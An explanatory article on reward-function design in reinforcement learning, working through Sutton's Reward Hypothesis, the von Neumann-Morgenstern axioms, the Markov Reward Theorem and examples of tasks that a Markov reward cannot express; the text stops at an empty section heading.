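# Reward-function choice in reinforcement learning and the Reward Hypothesis

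## How a reward function determines what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. People apply the method to board games, robots, trading and language models, and each time someone has to write the rule or build a substitute for it. The choice matters a lot because the agent receives no other statement of its task. Richard Sutton's Reward Hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as a reward function.

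### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which reinforcement learning inherited from optimal control, the engineering study of how to steer a system over time. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the model. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state.

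Suppose an agent stands at a fork, where it can leave or walk down a path of five cells. The states are the fork and the five cells. The actions are "leave" and "walk" at the fork, and only "walk" on the path. The reward function gives 1 for leaving, 10 for the step out of the fifth cell, and 0 for every other step. Leaving and stepping out of the fifth cell both end the run, and the 10 arrives five steps later than the 1 would have.

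This example is deterministic. In general, the environment has a probability p(s′, r | s, a) of moving to state s′ and producing reward r after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

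A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always walk" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the fork". The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two purposes for γ. It keeps the return finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. It also gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. γ can be interpreted as the chance that the run continues after each step. At 0.9, the agent at the fork would then have a 59% chance of lasting long enough to collect the reward of 10.

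With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the path is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and an agent that maximises return takes it. With γ at 0.5, the path is worth 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.31, and the agent leaves. The best choice switches at a γ of roughly 0.63. The rewards and the path are the same throughout, so the rewards alone don't determine which behaviour is best.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy. The table gives the value of walking on from each state.

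| Discount factor | Fork | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10 |

Each entry equals the reward on the next step plus γ times the entry to its right. This relation between neighbouring states is the Bellman equation, and most learning algorithms use it. Policies that choose randomly between actions also have values. At a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a fair coin at the fork is worth the average of 1 and 5.9, about 3.45.

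### How learning uses the reward

An agent rarely knows the table in advance, so it has to estimate the values from the rewards it receives or adjust its policy directly. Suppose an agent that adjusts its policy directly starts with the coin toss, so its expected return is 3.45. A run in which it walks returns 5.9, which is better than expected, and the algorithm makes walking a little more likely. A run in which it leaves returns 1, and leaving becomes less likely. With γ at 0.5, the coin toss is worth about 0.66, and the same procedure makes leaving more likely and walking less likely. Murphy calls methods of this kind policy gradients, with the expected return as a baseline.

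Value estimates change by a similar correction. After each step, temporal-difference learning moves the old estimate for a state part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction covers half the gap. The first walk down the path raises the estimate for cell 5 from 0 to 5 and leaves the rest at zero, because the agent had already passed the other cells when it received the 10. The second walk raises the estimate for cell 4. At the fork, the estimate for walking stays at zero until the sixth walk and first rises above 1 on the ninth.

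Meanwhile, leaving earns a reward of 1 at the first attempt. An agent that has tried it once will keep leaving unless something makes it experiment. A common remedy is to have the agent act at random on, say, one step in ten. Half of its random choices at the fork are walks, so it walks about once every 20 runs and takes about 180 runs on average to complete nine walks. Walking is the best policy under the reward function, but for most of those runs the agent's preferred action is still to leave.

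### Rewards that depend on history

All the rewards so far depend only on the state and action at the latest step, and perhaps the state that follows. Such a reward is called a Markov reward. Suppose the agent can also rest on the path, and the designer wants to give the reward of 10 only if it never rested. On the final step, an agent that rested and one that did not are in the same cell taking the same action, so a Markov reward must give the 10 to both or to neither.

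One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history. The other is to record in the state whether the agent has rested, which makes the reward Markov again. Murphy observes that expanding the state can always restore the Markov property, at worst by storing the entire past. But the number of histories grows quickly. With two choices per step, there are more than a million after twenty steps, and the agent will encounter hardly any of them twice. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, and they study only Markov rewards.

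Practical tasks do not always allow that. Murphy's example is MineDojo, a project in which agents play the video game Minecraft towards goals written in plain language, such as shearing a sheep for its wool. A single frame often does not show whether the agent has achieved the goal, so the project trained a reward model that takes in the last several frames.

### The designer and the agent

The goal belongs to whoever builds or commissions the agent, while the agent receives only numerical rewards. Abel and colleagues illustrate this separation with a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice first decides what she wants, then looks for a reward function that will lead Bob to do it. She can go wrong at either stage, and the second can fail even if she gets the first right. She may also know things that Bob cannot observe. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes this difference in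 its formal treatment by giving the designer a separate stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's, from which she produces the agent's learning signal. For example, the designer may care a good deal that the path from the fork crosses a neighbour's vegetable bed, but the agent's state consists only of a cell number.

A designer can easily leave part of a goal out of the reward function. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a designer wants a robot to get out of a maze and gives it a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot stops improving because every policy that eventually escapes has a return of exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The more usual reward of −1 for every step spent inside gives faster escapes a higher return.

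Sutton and Barto also treat the reward calculation as outside the agent, even when both run on the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, draws the boundary differently. He points out that in practice the environment contains no critic that gives rewards, and the designer builds the reward function along with the rest of the machine. The two accounts are compatible, but Sorg's makes it clearer that the reward is a design decision like any other.

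### Defining the task and guiding the learning

A designer who chooses the reward can use it to define the task, by fixing which behaviour counts as better, and to guide learning, by supplying hints along the way (Abel and colleagues call them "bread crumbs"). The fork example has no hints, which is why the agent needs so many runs. A small reward for each cell would speed up learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes this guidance as a teacher replacing the original reward, often one given only at the goal, with a more informative one.

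Researchers disagree about whether a reward function should guide the agent towards a goal as well as specify it. Sutton and Barto advise against this. They argue that a chess program should receive reward only for winning, since a program that is also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Sorg disagrees, arguing that a reward given only at the end of a game is hard to learn from and that rewarding the capture of the opponent's queen might help, though he accepts that this capture is not the designer's goal. He proposes using one reward function to judge the result and another to train the agent. The designer would choose the second according to how well an agent trained on it scores on the first.

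Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* and tested it with a simulated agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. They defined fitness as the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and many produced higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. The size of the penalty mattered, since some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but led to lower fitness.

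Sorg's own experiment used a similar grid, with worms worth 0.04 and fish worth 1, where the agent could catch a fish only by carrying a worm to it. When the agent had up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function for it to learn from led it to sit and eat worms. With 26,000 steps or more, the best one led it to fish. The designer valued worms and fish the same in both cases, but only the agent with more steps had time to learn the harder skill and benefit from it. Both experiments used brute-force search in toy worlds to find their reward functions, which would be impractical for a large problem. But they show that the reward function that best states the designer's goal need not be the best one to learn from. The two can differ because the agent is limited. An agent that could already maximise the designer's reward would gain nothing from a second one.

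### Why the whole ordering of policies matters

A reward function ranks every policy, so checking only that the reward-maximising policy behaves as the designer wants leaves the rest of the ranking unchecked. From a given starting state, each policy has one expected return, and sorting the policies by expected return gives the policy ordering.

Suppose the agent at the fork can also give up in the first cell of the path, which ends the run with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 5.9 for finishing the path, 1 for leaving and 0 for giving up. If giving up instead gives a reward of 2, its return is 1.8 after one step of discounting. Finishing the path is still the best policy, but giving up now ranks above leaving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that two reward functions with the same policy ordering have the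 same best policies, but that reward functions with the same best policies may order the other policies differently.

The difference matters because training usually ends short of the top of the ordering. Sutton and Barto say of learning an optimal policy that "in practice this rarely happens", and give backgammon as an example. It has about 10²⁰ states, so solving its Bellman equation exactly would have taken the fastest computers of 2018 thousands of years. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) reports that agents with neural-network policies failed to learn the best behaviour they generated during training, which performed two to three times better than the policies they learned.

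An agent at the fork that never learns to finish the path will choose the best remaining option. It leaves under the first set of rewards, but under the second it walks in and gives up, which could be the outcome the designer least wanted. Abel and colleagues make the same point with a standard grid world that contains a goal and a fire. Saying only that the agent should reach the goal as fast as possible leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, and a designer would normally have a view on that.

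When the reward and the designer's wishes rank all policies identically, every step towards higher expected return is also a step towards what the designer wants, as a contributor to LessWrong's *reward function design a starter pack* notes. Partial training is safe in this respect, but the shared ranking does not determine how many such steps the agent takes. Sorg found that reward functions with the same ranking can still produce different behaviour in a limited learner, because they affect what it tries first.

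## What the Reward Hypothesis claims and the preferences it requires

Sutton's Reward Hypothesis is a claim about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". It holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar (a single number), called the reward, which the agent receives at each step. If this is true, a designer can, at least in principle, find a reward function for any goal; otherwise, some goals have none.

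Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the statement to 2004. Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook uses nearly the same words, and its historical notes credit the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting the idea. Reward in this sense is distinct from feelings such as pleasure and pain. Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas drew this distinction in a 2023 discussion that Taha describes, though they disagreed about the exact relation. An athlete, for example, may endure painful training for a goal she finds rewarding.

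### Goals and intelligence

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton gave the same definition in a discussion that AIhub published. If this definition is right and every goal amounts to maximising reward, as the hypothesis claims, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three co-authors, draws this conclusion and gives the fullest analysis of Sutton's statement.

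In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a separate hypothesis, "reward is enough". They suggested that an agent's intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, can be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, a squirrel's perception and memory serve to get it more reward. This hypothesis is about what intelligence is for and how it could arise, so someone could accept that every goal has a reward function and still doubt that maximising one would produce language.

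Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the newer claim that a single reward could account for learning and imitation, but doubt that it could account for the full range of human language or social intelligence, where an agent has to weigh several aims at once. Someone trying to persuade a friend, for instance, may also want to keep the friend's trust. Vamplew and colleagues add that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Silver and his co-authors had anticipated some of this by arguing that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum cannot represent every trade-off an agent might want to make. This reply also bears on Sutton's original hypothesis, since a trade-off between aims is itself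 a goal.

### What counts as a goal

Whether the Reward Hypothesis is true depends on what a goal is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that it is true if a goal is a fixed deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. The designer can then give a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other.

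This needs a small change when an action can end the run. Suppose the designer wants the agent at the fork to leave. Leaving earns +1 and ends the run. Walking earns −1 at the fork, but the agent then takes five steps on the path, each earning +1 because walking is the only action available there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return for walking is about 2.7, so the agent walks. The designer can avoid this by giving 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it, because the highest possible return is then 0, which only an agent that never departs can get.

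The result is true but not very useful. The designer has to know the right policy before writing the reward, and people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know it. Bowling and colleagues object that if goals are defined as behaviour, intelligence is needed for little more than carrying out a policy that someone has already specified.

They define a goal instead as a preference over histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. Since chance affects most outcomes, the preference has to cover lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories, such as finishing the path with probability 0.7 and giving up with probability 0.3. The environment limits which lotteries are available but does not affect the preference, so a designer can prefer a history that no policy could bring about.

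Each policy produces a lottery over histories of any given length. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery is at least as good. Suppose that, with no discounting, one policy earns 1 per step from the start, while another earns nothing for ten steps and then 2 per step. The second policy draws level at step 20 and stays ahead after that, so it ranks higher. The rule works for both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. The hypothesis holds for a preference if some reward function ranks every pair of policies as the preference does.

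### The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Numbers can represent a preference only if it is orderly. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions that are enough for numbers to represent a preference over lotteries.

**Completeness** requires that, for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this condition, but someone who has no view on how they compare does not.

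**Transitivity.** A designer who prefers finishing the path to leaving, and leaving to giving up, must prefer finishing to giving up. If she preferred giving up to finishing, her preferences would form a cycle. No numbers could match them, because each outcome's number would have to be larger than itself.

**Independence.** Mixing the same alternative into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which is better. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both give you chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives you an apple and the other a banana. You should prefer the coin with the apple. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, you get chocolate either way, and if it shows heads, you are choosing between an apple and a banana,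 and you prefer the apple.

**Continuity** requires that if the designer ranks finishing above leaving and leaving above giving up, some gamble between finishing and giving up is exactly as good to her as leaving. She may prefer the gamble at a 99% chance of finishing and prefer leaving at 1%, so there should be a break-even probability in between. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that she would refuse any chance of them, however small, for a modest gain.

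Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The break-even probabilities determine these numbers. Give finishing a utility of 1 and giving up a utility of 0. If the designer is indifferent between leaving and a gamble with a 30% chance of finishing and a 70% chance of giving up, leaving has a utility of 0.3. She should then prefer an even chance of finishing or giving up, which has an expected utility of 0.5, to leaving.

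The scale is arbitrary in the same way as a temperature scale. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15 for finishing, 8 for leaving and 5 for giving up, which represent the same preference.

### From utilities to rewards

These utilities belong to whole histories, but a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward one step at a time. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the conversion is easy. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the utility of the history:

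r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here t is a step (an observation and an action), h is the history before it, and h·t is that history with the step added at the end. Suppose the empty history has utility 0 and the utilities after one, two and three steps are 2, 1 and 6. The rewards are the changes in utility, 2, −1 and 5. They add up to 6, the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities always cancel.

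If rewards can depend on the whole history, the Reward Hypothesis holds for every preference that satisfies the four axioms. But calculating such a reward requires remembering the history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or designer with limited memory might be unable to do it. Most learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step and requires preferences to satisfy a fifth axiom.

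### Temporal γ-Indifference

The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, describes how a preference changes when the same step comes before both alternatives. Let A and B be lotteries over histories, and let t·A mean that step t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires the gap between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the gap between A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t but not on A or B.

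A preference only ranks things, so it may seem unable to express the size of a gap. But a comparison of lotteries can do this. Suppose a designer is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), which rearranges to u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). In other words, A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. With unequal probabilities, she can express that one gap is half or a third of another. This lets Bowling and colleagues write the axiom using only lotteries, where ~ stands for indifference:

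1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Suppose u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4 and γ(t) = 0.5, and that the step itself earns nothing. Putting the step in front halves both utilities, so t·A is worth 5 and t·B is worth 2. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 3. The probabilities in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3, and the two lotteries are worth the same:

2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 4 = 14/3

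2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 14/3

If the step also earned a reward of 3, t·A would be worth 8 and t·B would be worth 5. The value of both lotteries would rise to 20/3, so the designer would still be indifferent between them. The axiom therefore doesn't limit how good or bad the step is.

When γ(t) is 1, the gap stays the same, so a designer given an even chance of a wonderful history and a dull one does not mind which of them the extra step delays.

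This axiom holds for the designer from the previous section, who gives 10 for finishing the path only if the agent never rested. The discount γ can be 1 for every walking step and 0 for resting. An agent that has rested still earns 10 on the last step, but the discount multiplies that reward by 0.

A slightly different goal does break the axiom. Suppose finishing is worth 10 without a rest and 4 after any number of rests. The first rest removes 60% of the value of finishing, while later rests remove nothing, so no single γ for resting can describe both.

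### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward can represent it. More precisely, there must be a utility function u that represents the preference, a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the empty history has utility 0 and, for every step t and every history h that follows it,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

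Suppose three steps give rewards of 2, 3 and 10, with discounts of 0.5 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. Working backwards, we get 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 for the last two steps and 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 for the whole history. This calculation is the same as in the table of values for the fork, except that the discount can differ from step to step. In 2017, the computer scientist Martha White proposed discounts of this kind, which depend on the transition the agent has just made. If γ(t) is always 1, the utility is the sum of the rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the utility is the usual discounted return. A value of 0 works like the end of an episode, since later rewards don't count.

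The preference determines the discount factor γ as well as the reward r. At the fork, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 made leaving better than walking. On this account, the two values of γ express different goals even though the rewards are the same. A designer who keeps her software's default of 0.99 has therefore made a choice about the goal, perhaps without noticing.

The proof is short. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the first four axioms provide a utility function, and its zero point is free, so the empty history can have utility 0. Define the reward r(t) as the utility of the history that contains only step t. Now apply Temporal γ-Indifference with a history h in place of A and the empty history in place of B. Taking expected utilities on both sides gives

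1/(1 + γ(t)) u(t·h) + 0 = 1/(1 + γ(t)) r(t) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) u(h)

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) produces the formula in the theorem.

For the other direction, the formula implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, so the expression has the same value when B replaces A. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the axiom. The formula applies to single histories, but it carries over to lotteries because step t multiplies every history's utility by the same factor and adds the same amount. The authors have also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

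They also give a procedure for finding the rewards. It sorts every single step, along with every step repeated twice, from worst to best, and uses break-even gambles to turn the ranking into utilities. The utility of a single step is its reward. Repeating the step then reveals the discount:

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If one occurrence of a step is worth 4 and two in a row are worth 6, the step's discount is 0.5. The formula does not work for a step worth 0, so the designer would have to compare longer histories in that case. The procedure needs far fewer comparisons than there are histories because it uses only histories of one or two steps. But it assumes, without testing, that the preference satisfies the axioms.

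### Earlier results and related conditions

Silviu Pitis connected the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to reinforcement learning in 2019. According to Bowling and colleagues, he showed that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference that seems rational, and he gave conditions under which a discount factor that depends on the state and action can.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result with a single extra axiom, memorylessness, which requires that a preference between two futures from the same state not depend on what happened before that state. They argue that this is reasonable in a Markov world because a state that contains everything needed to predict the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. Under this axiom, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can be greater than 1, which would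 suit a step that doubles the stakes for the rest of a game.

These multipliers can make a journey worse overall even when both of its halves are better. Suppose a traveller takes either a scenic road, with a reward of 5, or a motorway, with a reward of 4, and then stays at either a good hotel, worth 10, or a poor one, worth 8. If the scenic road multiplies the value of what follows by 0.1 and the motorway multiplies it by 1, the scenic road and the good hotel total 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, while the motorway and the poor hotel total 4 + 1 × 8 = 12. The traveller should still choose the good hotel whichever road she took.

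Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule out such cases with a stronger condition, additivity, under which the utility is a plain sum of rewards. The table compares these conditions with Temporal γ-Indifference.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h | Multiplier on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h) | Any positive number |
| Temporal γ-Indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | From 0 to 1 |
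| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Always 1 |

They also consider goals for which only the starting and final states matter. Their examples are chess and freestyle swimming, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. For these goals, the utility of a history is the score of its final state minus the score of its starting state.

### When the designer holds the preference

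The theorem applies most directly to an agent that pursues its own preference and can work out the reward from its own observations. Usually, though, a designer holds the preference and the agent only receives a signal. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by applying the axioms to histories of what the designer observes. If her preference satisfies the axioms, there is a Markov reward that depends on her latest observation.

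In the example of the neighbour's vegetable bed, she can penalise any damage she sees, so her reward is Markov from her point of view. But to the agent, the same action in the same cell sometimes brings a penalty and sometimes doesn't. The theorem guarantees that the reward ranks policies as she does, but an agent that cannot see the vegetables may be unable to follow the best policy.

Her observations can also include a record of the past, such as whether the agent has already rested. A first rest and a later rest are then different steps, so the first can have a discount of 0.4 and later ones a discount of 1. This makes finishing worth 10 without a rest and 4 after one or more rests, which is the goal that violated the axiom earlier.

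The designer could send the agent rewards and discounts as two separate signals. Bowling and colleagues instead have her multiply each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. After a first rest, for example, she would send 4 for finishing instead of 10. The agent still receives one number per step, as is standard, but the designer has to keep track of the discounts.

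### Objections to the axioms

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found that people's choices violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in many ways. If human goals violate the axioms, the theorem does not cover "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A person can have a consistent goal of saving for a house and still spend the money on impulse.

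That answer works for lapses, but some violations look more like considered preferences. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953. In a common version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). The second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both.

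Within each choice, both options give the same result in 89% of cases, and the two choices differ only in what that result is. Independence therefore requires the same answer both times. Some people change their minds when they see this, but others stand by both choices because they value certainty. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the example as a reason independence excludes risk-sensitive goals.

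Their main objection is to completeness. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has argued that some values cannot be compared, at least not without saying in what respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and a good breakfast. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann also criticised completeness for requiring too much of the person who holds the preference.

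Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra $100 a year should be enough to make you choose the one that offers it. A person torn between a career in medicine and one in music would probably still be torn after the offer of another $100. A utility function cannot represent this person's preferences, because it would have to assign the two careers equal values, and the extra $100 would make one value higher.

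A more practical reply is that an agent has to act. A robot that must choose between helping one person and being fair to another will choose somehow, and a reward function at least makes the choice consistent. This seems right, but it shows only that a designer needs some rule for such cases, not that the rule reflects a comparison she believes in. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to recognise that writing a Markov reward imposes all five axioms on the goal, and to consider other ways of describing goals when that is a problem. They do not propose giving up rewards.

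Temporal γ-Indifference is the hardest of the five axioms to defend as a requirement of rationality. A designer who values finishing at 10 without a rest and at 4 after one or more rests is not being inconsistent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that the present state should contain everything relevant. By that standard, if the past matters to the designer, the state was missing something, so their argument is about how to define the state. The fifth axiom therefore depends partly on what the designer chose to record in the state, whereas the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern whether a goal is coherent.

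### Reward as a notation

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation, like the words and grammar of a language, and the preference it represents as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because another reward function could use different numbers and rank all behaviour in the same way. Two such functions are like the sentences "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex", which differ in form but describe the same event.

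They also show why it helps to keep goals separate from behaviour. For example, a rat might want a large piece of cheese, a small blue piece on the left and a small pink piece on the right. It knows the best route for collecting the large and blue pieces, and the best route for collecting the large and pink ones. If it averages the two routes, it may walk up the middle and miss both small pieces. If it combines the goals before planning, it can collect all three. Unlike a fixed policy, a preference can be combined in this way with new goals or new facts about the world.

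On this view, the Markov Reward Theorem describes what one notation, the Markov reward, can express. Abel and Ho compare this notation with others, including formal logic with terms for time and short programs that calculate rewards. Several of these can express goals that a Markov reward can't, such as "visit the kitchen, then the garage". Markov rewards remain popular largely because they are easy to compute with, one step at a time, as in the table for the fork.

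## Goals that a reward on single steps cannot express

It is not obvious from the five axioms which practical tasks a Markov reward fails to express. Abel and colleagues looked for such tasks by fixing an environment's states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, describing behaviour that a designer might want there, and asking whether any Markov reward would express it.

### Three ways to state a task

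A designer can define a task by listing the policies she would accept. A reward expresses this task if the acceptable policies all have the same expected return and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

She can also rank policies as excellent, tolerable or dangerous. The ranking may be partial, so she need not compare every pair. Or she can rank trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run of fixed length. She can then say, for example, that the agent should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or at least get to a halfway point within twenty.

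Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task has instances that no Markov reward can express. One small example is enough to show this for all three.

### A robot that should act differently in two rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates hourly between the kitchen and the hall, whatever it does. In each room it can clean or recharge. The designer wants it to clean in one room and recharge in the other, but doesn't mind which room it cleans. She therefore accepts two of the four deterministic policies.

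The return of each policy is the total discounted reward from the kitchen plus the total from the hall. Write V(clean, recharge) for the return when the robot cleans in the kitchen and recharges in the hall. Then

V(clean, recharge) + V(recharge, clean) = V(clean, clean) + V(recharge, recharge)

because both sides contain the same four totals, one for each action in each room. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the task. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest return, the other two have to tie with them.

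The proof doesn't depend on the discount factor, and Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities would not help either. The proof also covers trajectories, since a two-hour run visits each room only once but has the same four totals.

The looser version of acceptability does help with a slightly different task. Suppose the designer accepts anything except recharging in both rooms. If the three acceptable policies all earned the same total, the equation would require the fourth to earn it too. But a reward of 1 for cleaning and 0 for recharging gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring the discount. All three acceptable policies then beat the unacceptable one, although they are not equally good.

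A larger example is a grid in which the agent should pick any direction and keep moving that way. If "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then up and right are both optimal actions in every cell, so an agent that zigzags between them is also optimal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, traces reward's inability to express some goals to the fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. A designer may want a robot to recharge in the hall after it cleans the kitchen, but to clean after it recharges in the kitchen. The axiom rules this out because it lets an earlier step shrink the preference for one future over another but not reverse it.

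### A task about a room the robot never enters

The other counterexample has a different cause. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and can stay there or go to the hall. The only acceptable policy is to stay when in the kitchen and clean when in the hall. A robot that follows this policy never enters the hall. Neither does one that stays in the kitchen but would recharge in the hall, so the two policies earn the same return under any reward.

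Bowling and colleagues do not accept this as a goal, because they define goals as preferences over histories and the two policies produce exactly the same histories. This seems right, even if a designer cares what the robot would do if someone carried it into the hall. If that can happen, the environment should give it some probability, and then the policies produce different histories and a reward can separate them. Such a change does not help with the task of acting differently in the two rooms, where the robot already visits both.

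### Testing whether a suitable reward exists

For a small environment, a computer can settle whether a task is expressible. The method relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on each state and action is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

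With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in the kitchen and alternates between the kitchen and the hall has weights of about 5.26 for the kitchen and 4.74 for the hall. If it cleans in the kitchen and recharges in the hall, its return is about 5.26 times the reward for cleaning in the kitchen plus 4.74 times the reward for recharging in the hall.

The rewards are the unknowns, so "this policy beats that one" becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming is then used to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest margin. If that margin is zero, there is no suitable reward. For the robot, cleaning only in the kitchen has to beat cleaning in both rooms, so recharging in the hall must earn more than cleaning there. But cleaning only in the hall also has to beat recharging in both rooms, which requires the opposite, so no reward is suitable.

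Comparing every policy would be slow, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compare its members only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time. Any series of such improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one passes through a neighbour, so if the acceptable policies outperform the neighbours, they outperform all other unacceptable policies too.

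The test runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a ranking of policies, that size includes the length of the ranking, which can be very long. The polynomial-time result also holds only if rewards can take any value. If they are limited to 0 and 1, deciding whether any such reward fits a ranking is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

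A more serious limitation is that the test requires the exact transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, which the designer seldom has. The test is more useful for finding out how common inexpressible tasks are.

### How often random tasks fail

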